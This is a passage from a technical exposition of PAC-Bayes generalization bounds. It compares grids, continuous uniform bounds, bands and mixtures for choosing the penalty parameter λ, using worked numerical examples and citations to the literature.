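Bounds in expectation have a similar problem. The user may choose λ from the average KL divergence, but choosing a new λ for each sample requires moving the optimisation over λ inside the expectation. Catoni's *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning* (2006) notes that this would take extra technical work and slightly increase the bound. Catoni leaves that work to the high-probability bounds, which he regards as the only rigorous foundation for choosing among estimators adaptively.

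### The grid theorem

The remedy is to write down a finite list of candidate values before drawing the sample. Let λ₁, …, λ_K be any K positive numbers fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(K/δ))/λ, for all ρ and all λ in the grid at once.

To prove this, we apply the fixed-λ bound to each of the K grid values with confidence parameter δ/K. Each bound fails with probability at most δ/K, so the probability that at least one fails is at most δ. The only change to the bound is that ln(1/δ) becomes ln(K/δ). The user can then look at the sample, train any number of posteriors, and report the smallest right-hand side over all pairs of posterior and grid value.

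Alquier proves the theorem with a single use of Markov's inequality. For each grid value λ, let V be the exponential of the largest value, over all posteriors ρ, of λ·E_ρ[R − r] − KL(ρ‖π) − λ²/(8n). By the earlier proof, each V has mean at most 1, so the sum of the K variables has mean at most K. The variables are all positive, so the largest is at most their sum and also has mean at most K. By Markov's inequality, the largest is at least K/δ with probability at most δ, which proves the theorem.

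Without more information about the K variables, the factor K is unavoidable. In the earlier example, a whole number is drawn from 1 to 20. If the k-th variable is 20 when the number is k and 0 otherwise, each variable has mean 1 and reaches 20 with probability 0.05, but one of them always equals 20.

The union bound over λ is loose because bounds for neighbouring values tend to fail on the same samples. For a single fixed predictor, the bound at λ fails when the gap exceeds λ/(8n) + ln(1/δ)/λ. A gap that exceeds one threshold also exceeds every smaller one, so the failure sets are nested. The chance that some bound fails is therefore the chance that the tightest one fails, and a grid of any size needs no correction, although the theorem still includes a ln K term. With many posteriors the failure sets need not be nested, but they still overlap, and bounds that avoid a grid use this overlap.

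### Unequal weights

As in the union bound over predictors, the shares of δ need not be equal. If the values λ_k have weights w_k that sum to at most one, ln(K/δ) becomes ln(1/w_k) + ln(1/δ). This also works for an infinite list. A common choice is w_j = 6/(π²j²) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on (π is the number 3.14…). These weights sum to one because the sum of 1/j² is π²/6. *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation* (2019) uses them to choose λ in another of Catoni's bounds.

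The union bound then adds a term of 0.50 + 2·ln j for the j-th value. With ten equally weighted values, the term is ln 10 = 2.30 for each, so only the first two values on the infinite list have a smaller term. The tenth has a term of 5.1. Unequal weights help a user who has a good guess at λ and puts it first, or who cannot say in advance where the list should stop. In the fixed-λ bound, the user can say where it should stop, as the next calculations show.

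### How coarse the grid can be

Suppose the grid does not contain the best λ, and the user has to make do with a value that is t times as large. Of the two terms in the margin, one is then multiplied by t and the other by 1/t. They were equal at the best λ, so the margin grows by the factor

(t + 1/t)/2.

This factor is the same for t and 1/t, and it is close to 1 when t is. In a geometric grid, each value is q times the one before. Any λ between the two ends lies within a factor √q of some grid value, so rounding to that value gives a factor of at most (√q + 1/√q)/2 = cosh(½·ln q). The maximum increase is therefore 6% for q = 2, 13% for q = e and 74% for q = 10.

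The ends of the grid follow from the formula for the best λ. Since the KL divergence is never negative, the best λ is at least √(8n·ln(1/δ)), or 155 for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. When the best λ equals 4n, the smallest possible margin is 1, because both terms are ½. If the best λ is larger than 4n, the bound is vacuous for every λ. In this example, only values from 155 to 4,000 can matter. The largest is about 26 times the smallest, so five values spaced by a factor of 2 are enough to cover the range. The six powers of 2 from 128 to 4,096 also work and are rounder numbers.

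The ratio between the ends of the range is √(2n/ln(1/δ)), so the number of grid values K grows with the logarithm of n. If the values are spaced by a factor of 2, ten are enough for a million examples and fifteen for a billion. The ln K term from the union bound grows even more slowly. It is about 1.6 for five values, 2.3 for ten and 2.7 for fifteen.

A finer grid reduces the rounding loss but increases ln K. The table below shows the combined effect for the running example, where the KL divergence is ln 100. Each grid covers the range from 155 to 4,000, and the last column assumes that the best λ is midway between two grid values on a logarithmic scale.

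| Ratio between neighbours | Values needed | Largest rounding loss | Margin in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 4 | 13% | 0.076 |
| 2 | 5 | 6% | 0.072 |
| √2 | 10 | 1.5% | 0.071 |
| Fourth root of 2 | 19 | 0.4% | 0.073 |

The differences are small, so any value between √2 and 2 works. Replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ) raises the lower limit of 155 slightly, so these counts are slightly too high.

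### The price in the running example

In the running example, the user could have fixed λ = 247 in advance and needs no grid. With a grid, any increase in the bound above 0.062 therefore comes from not fixing λ.

| Grid | K | Value chosen | Margin | Risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value, fixed in advance | 1 | 247 | 0.062 | 0.322 |
| 128, 256, …, 4,096 | 6 | 256 | 0.069 | 0.329 |
| Powers of 2 from 1 to n | 10 | 256 | 0.071 | 0.331 |
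| Powers of e from 1 to n | 7 | e⁶ ≈ 403 | 0.074 | 0.334 |
| 1, 2, 3, …, n | 1,000 | 341 | 0.085 | 0.345 |

The grid in unit steps contains a nearly optimal λ, but it has the largest margin because its union-bound term, ln 1,000 = 6.9, exceeds the KL divergence. The grid of powers of e has a smaller union-bound term, but its values are too widely spaced. With K = 7 the best λ would be 276, and the nearest grid values are 148 and 403. If λ did not have to be rounded to one of these, the margin would be 0.069.

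*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* makes the same kind of comparison, with its invalid bound as the yardstick for the valid methods.

Alquier discusses the grids in the last two rows, and attributes the geometric one to Langford and Caruana and later to Catoni. He also turns each of them into a bound that holds for every λ between 1 and n, by rounding λ down to the nearest grid value. For the powers of e, this produces

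E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(ln(n)/δ))/(λ/e).

The formula uses ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 as the number of grid values when there are seven powers of e between 1 and 1,000, but this has a negligible effect on the bound. The division by e has a much larger effect, because it allows for the worst possible rounding in the second term without counting the reduction in the first. In the running example, the formula gives a margin of 0.114 at its best λ, while evaluating the bound at the seven grid values gives 0.074. The continuous form is convenient for studying how the bound behaves as n grows, but evaluating the bound at the grid values is better for a certificate.

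Another valid way to choose λ is to split the sample, using 500 of the 1,000 examples to find a good value and the other 500 to compute the bound. Even if this found the best λ exactly, the margin would be 0.087, which is larger than the margin from the grid.

### When the KL divergence really does vary

The grid is worth using when the KL divergence is unpredictable. In the earlier example with ten real-valued weights, the user could fix λ = 544 in advance only by assuming that the learned weight vector has length at most 3. The next table compares this choice with a grid of the six powers of 2 from 128 to 4,096.

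| Length of the learned vector | KL divergence | Margin at λ = 544 | Margin with the grid | Margin at the best λ, if known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 0.136 | 0.140 | 0.136 |
| 30 | 480 | 0.955 | 0.492 | 0.491 |

The grid adds 0.004 to the margin if the vector has the assumed length, but halves the margin if the vector is ten times as long. The increase becomes less noticeable as the KL divergence grows, because the grid only adds ln 6 ≈ 1.8 to the divergence.

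Alquier's procedure computes the Gibbs posterior for every λ in the grid, evaluates the bound for each, and keeps the λ and posterior with the lowest bound. Suppose again that the best of the 100 classifiers makes 260 mistakes and the other 99 make 300 each. On the six-value grid, the bounds on the average risk are 0.346, 0.329, 0.342, 0.397, 0.521 and 0.774, so the user keeps λ = 256.

The theorem covers only the values of λ on the grid, so the user can't replace 256 with a nearby value after seeing this result. The gain would be tiny anyway, since the formula gives its lowest margin at λ = 274, where it is 0.0685 instead of 0.0687. As before, the user may train the posterior with any value, and only the λ in the certificate has to come from the grid.

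The bound needs another correction if the user cannot compute the average empirical risk exactly. For a neural network, the usual method is to draw m networks from the posterior and average their training errors, which introduces sampling error. Banerjee and Montúfar add √(ln(2/δ′)/(2m)) to the measured average and let the whole bound fail with probability δ + δ′. With m = 1,000 and δ′ = 0.05, the added term is 0.043. *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation* uses a looser version without the 2 in front of m, which gives about 0.06.

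This correction covers one posterior. If a user estimates the risk of ten Gibbs posteriors, one for each grid value, and keeps the best, the choice depends partly on sampling noise. Dividing δ′ by ten restores the guarantee but raises the added term from 0.043 to 0.055. Choosing λ with one set of draws and computing the certificate with a fresh set avoids this increase, because the new draws are independent of the choice.

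### Grids over the prior's variance

The same theorem applies to anything else the user chooses after seeing the data, as long as the options were listed beforehand. The most common example is the variance of a normal prior. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, observe that no single variance is a good choice in general. They follow Langford and Caruana (2001), who used a union bound to choose from a discrete set.

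In the example with ten weights and a learned vector of length 30, most of the KL divergence of 480 comes from the distance between this vector and a prior of variance 1 centred at zero. A prior of variance 100 would have given a KL divergence of 57. The user may not switch to that prior after seeing the data, but may list six variances in advance (0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000) and pair each with the six values of λ. The union bound over the 36 pairs adds ln 36 = 3.6 to the KL divergence in the bound, and the margin falls from 0.49 to 0.19.

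Dziugaite and Roy use the infinite grid

σ² = c·exp(−j/b), for j = 1, 2, 3, …,

where c is an upper limit on the variance and b sets the precision, and they give the j-th value the weight 6/(π²j²). During training it would be awkward to search over whole numbers. They therefore replace j by b·ln(c/σ²), treat the variance as continuous and optimise it along with the weights of the network. When they evaluate the bound, they round the variance to the grid. The certificate belongs to the rounded value, so the approximation during training cannot invalidate it.

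The precision b matters far more here than the spacing of the grid for λ. If the prior variance is t times its best value, the KL divergence for d weights increases by

(d/2)·(1/t + ln t − 1).

This increase is proportional to the number of weights. With b = 1, neighbouring variances differ by a factor of e, so rounding to the nearest one changes the variance by a factor of at most √e. This adds at most 0.74 to the KL divergence for ten weights, but up to about 74,000 for a million. With b = 100, neighbouring variances differ by 1%, and rounding adds at most about 6 for a million weights.

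With c = 0.1 and b = 1, a variance of 0.001 is about the fifth value on the list, and the union bound adds 3.7. With b = 100, the same variance is about the 460th value, and the union bound adds 12.8. The finer grid therefore adds about nine units but saves up to 74,000 in rounding. A grid for λ can be coarse because an error in λ changes the margin by a fixed percentage, whatever the number of weights.

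Banerjee and Montúfar combine a grid of the form c·exp(−j/b) with a second union bound over a parameter β > 1. The second union bound multiplies the KL term by a factor α > 1 that the user fixes, much as rounding down multiplied it by e in Alquier's continuous form.

Some priors have several adjustable parameters, such as a separate variance for each layer of a network. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) handles this case with an ε-net, a finite set of points such that every allowed setting lies within a distance ε of one of them. It takes a union bound over this net and a second net for the penalty parameter. The resulting bound includes an error term, η, for the difference between the setting in use and the nearest point in the net.

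The number of points in such a net grows exponentially with the number of parameters, but its logarithm grows only linearly. Ten parameters with 100 values each give 100¹⁰ combinations, so the union bound adds a term of ln(100¹⁰) ≈ 46, which is small when the KL divergence is in the thousands. The term would be too large if the prior had as many adjustable parameters as the network has weights, so the paper assumes that the prior has far fewer.

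### Grids in papers of 2025 and 2026

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds for recommender systems that predict which films or songs a user will like. It uses δ = 0.01 and the same grid as the running example, the ten powers of 2 from 1 to 512. The range derived above for λ does not apply, because the loss is a squared error that is not restricted to values between 0 and 1. For the same reason, a different moment term replaces λ/(8n), but the grid still adds ln(10)/λ to the bound.

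On the MovieLens 20M data, the bounds of Guo and colleagues range from about 119 to 129, for risks between 59 and 62. The grid adds at most 2.3 to any of these bounds, and less if the chosen λ is above 1, so most of the gap between the risk and the bound has other causes.

The count K must include every choice made by comparing bounds. Guo and colleagues describe trying different combinations of λ and prior and keeping the tightest bound, but the term ln(10/δ) covers only the choice of λ. In the experiments they fix the prior's standard deviation at 0.001, which avoids one further choice, but they compute bounds for seven models on each dataset, each with its own prior centred on the trained model. Each bound holds with probability at least 0.99 on its own. Picking the model with the lowest bound while keeping that probability would require replacing the 10 with 70, which adds a further 1.9/λ.

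Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) also use a grid in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, where the goal is to choose experiments that yield as much information as possible. Here the posterior is a distribution over possible experiments, the sample is a set of simulated outcomes, and the guarantee is a lower bound on the expected information. The best λ depends on the learned distribution, which depends on the simulations, so they fix a finite grid of K values before simulating and give each value a share δ/K of the failure probability. The logarithm in their bound is multiplied by 2, so using the grid lowers the bound by 2·ln(K)/λ.

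In their experiments, however, Abdulsamad and colleagues did not choose λ in this way, because the bound contains constants that may be unknown in practice. They tried seven values from 10² to 10⁸ on a regression problem and measured how far the chosen experiments fell short of the best possible ones. The shortfall was 6% to 9% at λ = 10² and mostly between 1% and 3% for λ from 10⁵ to 10⁷. They used λ = 10⁶ elsewhere, and state that the comparison was not a formal tuning procedure.

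Their choice of λ = 10⁶ may be good for finding experiments but is unlikely to give a useful certificate. With 256 simulated outcomes, the term in their bound that grows with λ is then about 977 times the squared product of two of the unknown constants. Unless that product is very small, the guaranteed information is negative. A user could keep this value for training and certify with a much smaller one.

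*Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (Karagulyan and Alquier, 2026) uses the grid in a bound for dependent data, and the union bound again replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ). The displayed formula says that for all posteriors *there exists* a λ in the grid for which the inequality holds, but the union bound proves that it holds *for all* λ in the grid. The paper's next definition takes the minimum over the grid, which requires the stronger statement, because an inequality guaranteed only for some unidentified λ might fail at the λ with the smallest bound. The mistake is therefore in the formula's notation and doesn't affect the method.

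Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues object that the grid constructions of Langford and Caruana and of Catoni leave λ in the final formula. A later construction by Seldin and co-authors removes it, but needs a grid designed for each case and an explicit formula for the best λ. The fixed-λ bound for losses in [0, 1] has such a formula, which made the calculations above easy. For losses with other kinds of tails there may be none, which makes it harder to decide in advance where a grid should begin and end or to predict how much rounding λ will loosen the bound. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues divide the possible values of the KL divergence, rather than those of λ, into bands. Within each band, a single λ chosen in advance is close to optimal.

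## Bounds that hold for every penalty parameter at once

With a grid, the user must list values of λ in advance and round to one of them. Other bounds hold for every positive λ on a single high-probability event, so the user can compute the best λ from the data. The main way to get such bounds is to replace Hoeffding's quadratic bound on the exponential moment with the exact exponential moment of a 0-1 loss.

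### The exact moment of a 0-1 loss

A 0-1 loss with risk R equals 1 with probability R, so the average of exp(−(λ/n)·ℓ) is 1 − R·(1 − exp(−λ/n)). For n independent examples, the exponential moment of r is the n-th power of this number. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, keeps the formula as it stands and defines

Φ(R) = −(n/λ)·ln(1 − R·(1 − exp(−λ/n))).

This is van Erven's stand-in for the risk, M, worked out for a 0-1 loss. The moment then takes a very simple form:

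E_S[exp(λ(Φ(R) − r))] = 1.

For any other loss in [0, 1], the chord argument from the first proof of Hoeffding's lemma shows that the left-hand side is at most 1. The lemma implies that Φ(R) is at least R − λ/(8n), so using it here would only weaken the result. Catoni reports that he used a cruder moment bound, due to Bernstein, in earlier versions and found the exact moment simpler and tighter.

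The rest of the proof runs as before, with Φ(R) − r in place of R − r. Since Φ is convex, Φ of the average risk is at most the average of Φ. Solving for the risk gives Catoni's bound: for each λ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_ρ R ≤ [1 − exp(−(λ·E_ρ r + KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / [1 − exp(−λ/n)], for all ρ at once.

In the running example with λ = 247, this lowers the risk bound from 0.322 to 0.317. If the best classifier had made 10 mistakes instead of 260, the bound would fall from 0.072 to 0.046 with the same λ, and to 0.028 with λ = 1,033. If the classifier had made no mistakes, the bound would approach 1 − exp(−(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n), or 0.0076, as λ grew without limit.

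For a single predictor fixed in advance, the user can optimise λ without weakening the guarantee. The λ that gives the strongest statement depends on the risk R, which is unknown but does not vary with the sample, so the proof can use that λ. Whenever the bound holds at that λ, it also holds at every other λ. In Catoni's example, with n = 1,000, empirical risk r = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the upper bound on the risk is smallest at λ = 234, where it equals 0.2402, compared with 0.248 from Hoeffding's inequality. A PAC-Bayes bound has to cover predictors with many different risks, and no single λ is best for all of them.

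### The Seeger–Langford bound

The binary KL divergence compares two coins, one with probability r of heads and one with probability R:

kl(r‖R) = r·ln(r/R) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − r)/(1 − R)).

John Langford and Matthias Seeger's bound of 2001 controls this quantity instead of the difference R − r, and it contains no λ. Its proof needs the average of exp(n·kl(r‖R)) over samples. For a 0-1 loss, the probability of k mistakes is C(n, k)·Rᵏ·(1 − R)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n examples. When r = k/n, the exponential equals (k/n)ᵏ·(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ divided by Rᵏ·(1 − R)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The factors containing R cancel, which leaves

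ξ(n) = Σ C(n, k)·(k/n)ᵏ·(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to n.

The average is therefore the same for every classifier whose risk is strictly between 0 and 1. In *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, Maurer (2004) used Stirling's formula to show that this average lies between √n and 2√n for n ≥ 8, and that no loss in [0, 1] has a larger one. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues took a slightly better upper limit, 2 + √(2n), from his proof. For n = 1,000, the average is about 40.3, the lower limit is 31.6, and the two upper limits are 63.2 and 46.7. The calculations below use 46.7, whose logarithm is 3.84.

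Averaging over the prior, changing measure and applying Markov's inequality now give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(E_ρ r‖E_ρ R) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(ξ(n)/δ))/n, for all ρ at once.

The proof also uses the convexity of kl, which makes the divergence between the averages no larger than the average divergence. Maurer halved the ln n term by replacing the ln(2n) in the earlier bound with ln(2√n).

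The risk bound is the largest R that satisfies the inequality, which a computer can find. In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.01145 and the risk bound is 0.330. With 10 mistakes, the risk bound is 0.033.

A weaker form needs no computer. For r < R, differentiating kl with respect to R and integrating back gives

kl(r‖R) = ∫ (t − r)/(t(1 − t)) dt, with t running from r to R.

Since t(1 − t) is at most 1/4, the integral is at least 2(R − r)², which is Pinsker's inequality. It turns the Seeger–Langford bound into McAllester's:

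E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(ξ(n)/δ))/(2n)).

In the running example, the margin is 0.076 whatever the empirical risk r. This raises the risk bound only slightly at r = 0.26, from 0.330 to 0.336, but more than doubles it at r = 0.01, from 0.033 to 0.086.

### Catoni's bound for all λ

Catoni's bound has a parameter and the Seeger–Langford bound has none, yet Theorem 6 of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derives one from the other. They apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula to the two coins. A function on {heads, tails} has only two values, and only their difference matters, so the formula reduces to a maximum over one real number a:

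kl(r‖R) = max over a of { −a·r − ln(1 − R·(1 − exp(−a))) }.

If the Seeger–Langford inequality holds on a sample, then the maximum is at most (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(ξ(n)/δ))/n, and so is the expression in braces for every a. Setting a = λ/n and solving for R gives Catoni's bound with ln(ξ(n)/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). The bound holds on that sample for every λ > 0. Since a single event covers all these values of λ, no union bound is needed.

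Conversely, if the bounds hold for all λ, then the Seeger–Langford inequality holds. For fixed R, each λ gives a straight line in r that touches the curve kl(r‖R) from below, and the curve is the pointwise maximum of these lines. So kl(r‖R) is at most a given value exactly when every line is at most that value at r. Minimising the bound over λ therefore gives exactly the same number as numerical inversion. In the running example, the minimum is 0.330, at λ = 336.

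Germain and co-authors (2009), among others, had noticed the identity before, but Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues stated it as a PAC-Bayes bound. It is useful because the Seeger–Langford bound is not convex in the posterior, which makes it awkward to minimise directly. In Catoni's form, the best posterior for a given λ is the Gibbs posterior, and the user may now tune λ on the training sample. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses this form for its certificates.

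Replacing the outer exponential by a straight line leaves a bound that is linear in the empirical risk. For every γ > 1 at once,

E_ρ R ≤ γ·ln(γ/(γ − 1))·E_ρ r + γ·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(ξ(n)/δ))/n.

At γ = 2, the two factors are 1.39 and 2. For 10 mistakes in the running example, this gives a bound of 0.037. The best γ gives 0.034, which is almost as good as the exact inversion.

### A version for alternating minimisation

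Eight years earlier, Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, had found a looser bound with the same freedom. In the integral for kl, t(1 − t) is at most t, which is at most R, so kl(r‖R) is at least (R − r)²/(2R). The Seeger–Langford bound then implies that R − r is at most √(2R·C), where C stands for its right-hand side. The unknown R sits under the root. To get it out, they use the inequality √(xy) ≤ ½(ax + y/a), which is true for every positive a. With a = λ/n, this gives

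E_ρ R ≤ [E_ρ r + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(ξ(n)/δ))/λ] / [1 − λ/(2n)], for all ρ and all λ between 0 and 2n.

Van Erven's low-risk bound for a single predictor has the same form, without the KL divergence and ln ξ(n) terms, but it requires a fixed λ.

For a given λ, the Gibbs posterior minimises the right-hand side. For a given posterior, the best λ is

λ = 2n / (1 + √(1 + 2·E_ρ r/C)).

Alternating between the two updates lowers the bound at every step. In the earlier example, the best of the 100 classifiers makes 260 mistakes and each of the others makes 300. At a starting value of λ = 32, the posterior is close to uniform, and the second formula raises λ to 193. The Gibbs posterior at λ = 193 puts 96% of its weight on the best classifier. The next two rounds raise λ to 252 and then to 255, where it settles, with a risk bound of 0.349.

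Alternation could stop at a local minimum, since the bound is not jointly convex in ρ and λ. Thiemann and colleagues prove that it reaches the global minimum if few predictors are mediocre, meaning neither close to the best nor clearly worse. With their constants, at most eight of the 100 classifiers may have an empirical risk between 0.002 and 0.231 above the lowest. The other 99 are all 0.04 above it, so the condition fails badly here, but the bound still has a single minimum in λ. Thiemann and colleagues also never found a second minimum in their own experiments, even when the condition failed. Minimising the bound was also competitive with cross-validation, which trains many models on parts of the data and tests them on the rest, and is the usual way to tune such a parameter.

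The same trick makes other square-root bounds easier to train with. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) uses it to find a posterior, then evaluates the original bound at that posterior to get the certificate.

For t between r and R, t is at most R and 1 − t is at most 1 − r, so t(1 − t) is at most R(1 − r). *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) uses the resulting inequality to replace C by C·(1 − r) in the solved form of Thiemann's bound. It also presents the bound r + C + √(2rC) as new, but this is Theorem 9 of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues with a different proof. The bounds in the next table all relax the Seeger–Langford bound and use C = 0.01145.

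| Bound | Risk bound at r = 0.26 | Risk bound at r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeger–Langford, inverted numerically | 0.330 | 0.033 |
| Pinsker | 0.336 | 0.086 |
| Thiemann and colleagues, best λ | 0.349 | 0.040 |
| The same with C·(1 − r), 2025 | 0.335 | 0.040 |
| r + C + √(2rC) | 0.349 | 0.037 |

None of these formulas can give a tighter bound than numerical inversion, because each follows from it. They are useful for training and for seeing how the bound behaves. For certificates, a computer can do the inversion in no noticeable time, and *Bound to Disagree* includes a bound by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues that inverts twice. The inner inversion accounts for the error in estimating the posterior's empirical risk from a limited number of random draws. With 1,000 draws, a measured risk of 0.01 and a 5% allowance for failure, it adds 0.011, while the Hoeffding correction from the previous section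 adds 0.043.

### Splitting the events

All of the above relies on a loss in [0, 1]. The bands of KL divergence that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use in place of a grid need only some bound on the exponential moment. Band k contains the samples on which the divergence is more than k − 1 and at most k (band 1 also includes zero), for k from 1 to n. Each band uses the λ that is best for a divergence of k, and a union bound over the n bands gives each a share δ/n of the failure probability. For a loss in [0, 1],

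E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + √((KL(ρ‖π) + 1 + ln(n/δ))/(2n)), whenever KL(ρ‖π) ≤ n.

The 1 accounts for rounding the divergence up to the end of its band. Samples with a divergence above n do not matter much, because the margin would exceed 0.7. In the running example, the divergence of 4.6 falls in band 5, whose λ is 345, and the formula gives a margin of 0.088.

Bands that grow by a factor of e reduce the logarithm to ln(2 + ln n), but rounding can then multiply the KL divergence by e. With n = 1,000, this tightens the bound only when the divergence is below about 3.3, and in the running example it raises the margin to 0.094. Maurer had made the same objection to older bounds with ln ln n in place of ln n, because they are looser whenever the KL divergence grows faster than ln n, which he considered normal in machine learning. A better choice here is to keep bands of length 1 and give the k-th a share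 proportional to 1/k². The added term becomes 1.5 + 2·ln(KL(ρ‖π) + 1), the upper limit on the divergence disappears, and the margin falls to 0.079.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues acknowledge that the bands amount to a set of λ values, one for each band.

### Averaging over λ

A probability density over λ, chosen in advance, can replace the weighted grid. For each fixed λ and each predictor with gap Δ, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the mean of exp(λΔ − λ²/(8n)) by 1. If we average this variable over λ with that density, the mean is still at most 1, because we may swap the two averages. The union bound over a grid similarly uses a weighted sum but keeps only one term, whereas the integral keeps the contribution of every λ near the best one.

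Take a normal density with mean zero and standard deviation τ, which includes negative values of λ, and put c = τ²/(τ² + 4n). The integral has a closed form, and the result is

E_S[exp(2cnΔ²)] ≤ 1/√(1 − c).

This is the finite expectation that appeared in the previous section for a coin-tossing classifier under the normal approximation. Averaging over λ proves it as an upper bound for every loss in [0, 1]. The usual steps then give, for all posteriors at once,

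E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ½·ln(1/(1 − c)))/(2cn)).

With τ = 276, c is 0.95 and the margin in the running example is 0.069, about the same as with the six-value grid. A wider density suits a wider range of KL divergences. If τ is about 2n, c is 1 − 1/n, the added term is ½·ln n and the margin is 0.074. Covering all useful values of λ with one density therefore adds a term close to the ln ξ(n) of the Seeger–Langford bound.

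The user must now fix τ beforehand instead of λ, but τ needs much less care. With c = 0.99, the margin is 0.071 in the running example, where the smallest possible margin is 0.062, and 0.505 for a KL divergence of 500, where the smallest possible is 0.501. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues object to the extra parameter and point out that the method needs a moment bound that is quadratic in λ, or at least one the user can integrate.

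*A general recipe for data-adaptive anytime-valid envelopes for iterative algorithms* (2026) traces the method of mixtures to Jean Ville in 1939 and Abraham Wald in 1945. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) credits its modern form to Herbert Robbins and gives a case where it fails. Let λ be uniform on [0, 1], and let a variable equal 1 + 2ⁿ when λ lies between 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ and 2⁻ⁿ, and 1 otherwise. For each λ the variable equals 1 once n is large enough, but its average over λ is 1.5 for every n. A moment bound that holds only in the limit may therefore fail when averaged over λ. Hoeffding's bound holds for every n, so this problem does not arise here.

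### Comparing the prices

The next table compares the methods for n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of ln 100. The third column shows how much each method adds to KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ).

| Treatment of λ | Moment bound | Added term | Risk bound at r = 0.26 | Risk bound at r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 247 | Hoeffding | 0 | 0.322 | 0.072 |
| Six-value grid | Hoeffding | 1.8 | 0.329 | 0.079 |
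| Normal density, c = 0.95 | Hoeffding | 1.5, then all divided by 0.95 | 0.329 | 0.079 |
| Bands with weights 1/k² | Hoeffding | 4.9 | 0.339 | 0.089 |
| Fixed at 247 | Exact | 0 | 0.317 | 0.046 |
| Six-value grid | Exact | 1.8 | 0.324 | 0.030 |
| All λ at once | Exact | 3.8 | 0.330 | 0.033 |

At an empirical risk of 0.26, using the exact moment tightens the bound by about 0.005, but allowing any λ loosens it by more than that. The uniform bound is therefore looser than the bound for a good λ fixed in advance, even when the fixed-λ bound uses Hoeffding's lemma. At an empirical risk of 0.01, the exact moment more than halves the bound, and the choice of λ also matters more, because the best value moves from about 250 to about 1,000.

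The most surprising entry is the grid with the exact moment, which beats the uniform bound in both columns. Catoni also combined a grid with the exact moment, but his grid was an infinite list of powers of a number α > 1, with weight 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) on αᵏ. With α = 2, this adds ln 90 ≈ 4.5 at λ = 256, and the risk bound is 0.335. A user who can say where the list should stop gets a smaller bound.

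The extra term is about ln ln n for a geometric grid, plus a loss from rounding, and about ½·ln n for the uniform bound, so the gap widens as n grows. At a million examples, the term is 2.3 for a grid of ten values and ln ξ(n), about 7.3, for the uniform bound. But both bounds divide this term by n along with the KL divergence, which may be in the thousands for a neural network, so a difference of 5 has little effect. The loss from rounding λ to a grid value doesn't shrink in the same way, because it multiplies the whole margin. With n = 1,000 and a KL divergence of 480, Pinsker's form gives a margin of 0.493, while the six-value grid gives anything from 0.492 to 0.522, depending on where the best λ falls between grid values. For large models the uniform bound is usually the sensible default, if only because it leaves nothing to tune.

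### Whether ln ξ(n) is necessary

Minimising Catoni's fixed-λ bound over λ without correcting for the choice of λ gives the Seeger–Langford bound with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(ξ(n)/δ), which would be 0.316 in the running example. For a posterior concentrated on one of 100 listed classifiers, this value is valid by a union bound over the classifiers. Langford asked in 2002 whether the bound holds for general posteriors, and nobody had proved that it does when Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues took up the question in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021).

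They study a family of bounds that replaces kl by any convex function of the two risks, fixed before the data. The family includes Catoni's bounds and the Seeger–Langford bound. No member can be smaller on average than the Seeger–Langford bound without its ln ξ(n) term, so that version is the limit of the proof technique. They left open whether some convex function always reaches this limit. Maurer had already shown that his moment calculation cannot be improved in its order in n, and concluded that removing √n, if possible at all, would need "a completely different path".

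The ln ξ(n) term matters most for small samples. With n = 30, δ = 0.1, an empirical risk of 0.02 and a KL divergence of 1, one of the settings that Foong and colleagues use, the term raises the bound from 0.161 to 0.229. They also trained a neural network to represent the convex function, and its bounds came close to the limit in the cases they tried. A single λ fixed in advance was nearly as good when the possible datasets were similar. When half of the datasets had a KL divergence of 1 and the other half 50, the Seeger–Langford bound was tighter on average than the bound for any fixed λ, despite its extra term.

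A gambling argument leads to almost the same extra term in the bound. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) compares the wealth of a gambler who bets on the losses with the wealth from the best fixed bet in hindsight. The logarithms of the two wealths differ by at most ln √(2(n + 1)), which is 3.8 for n = 1,000.

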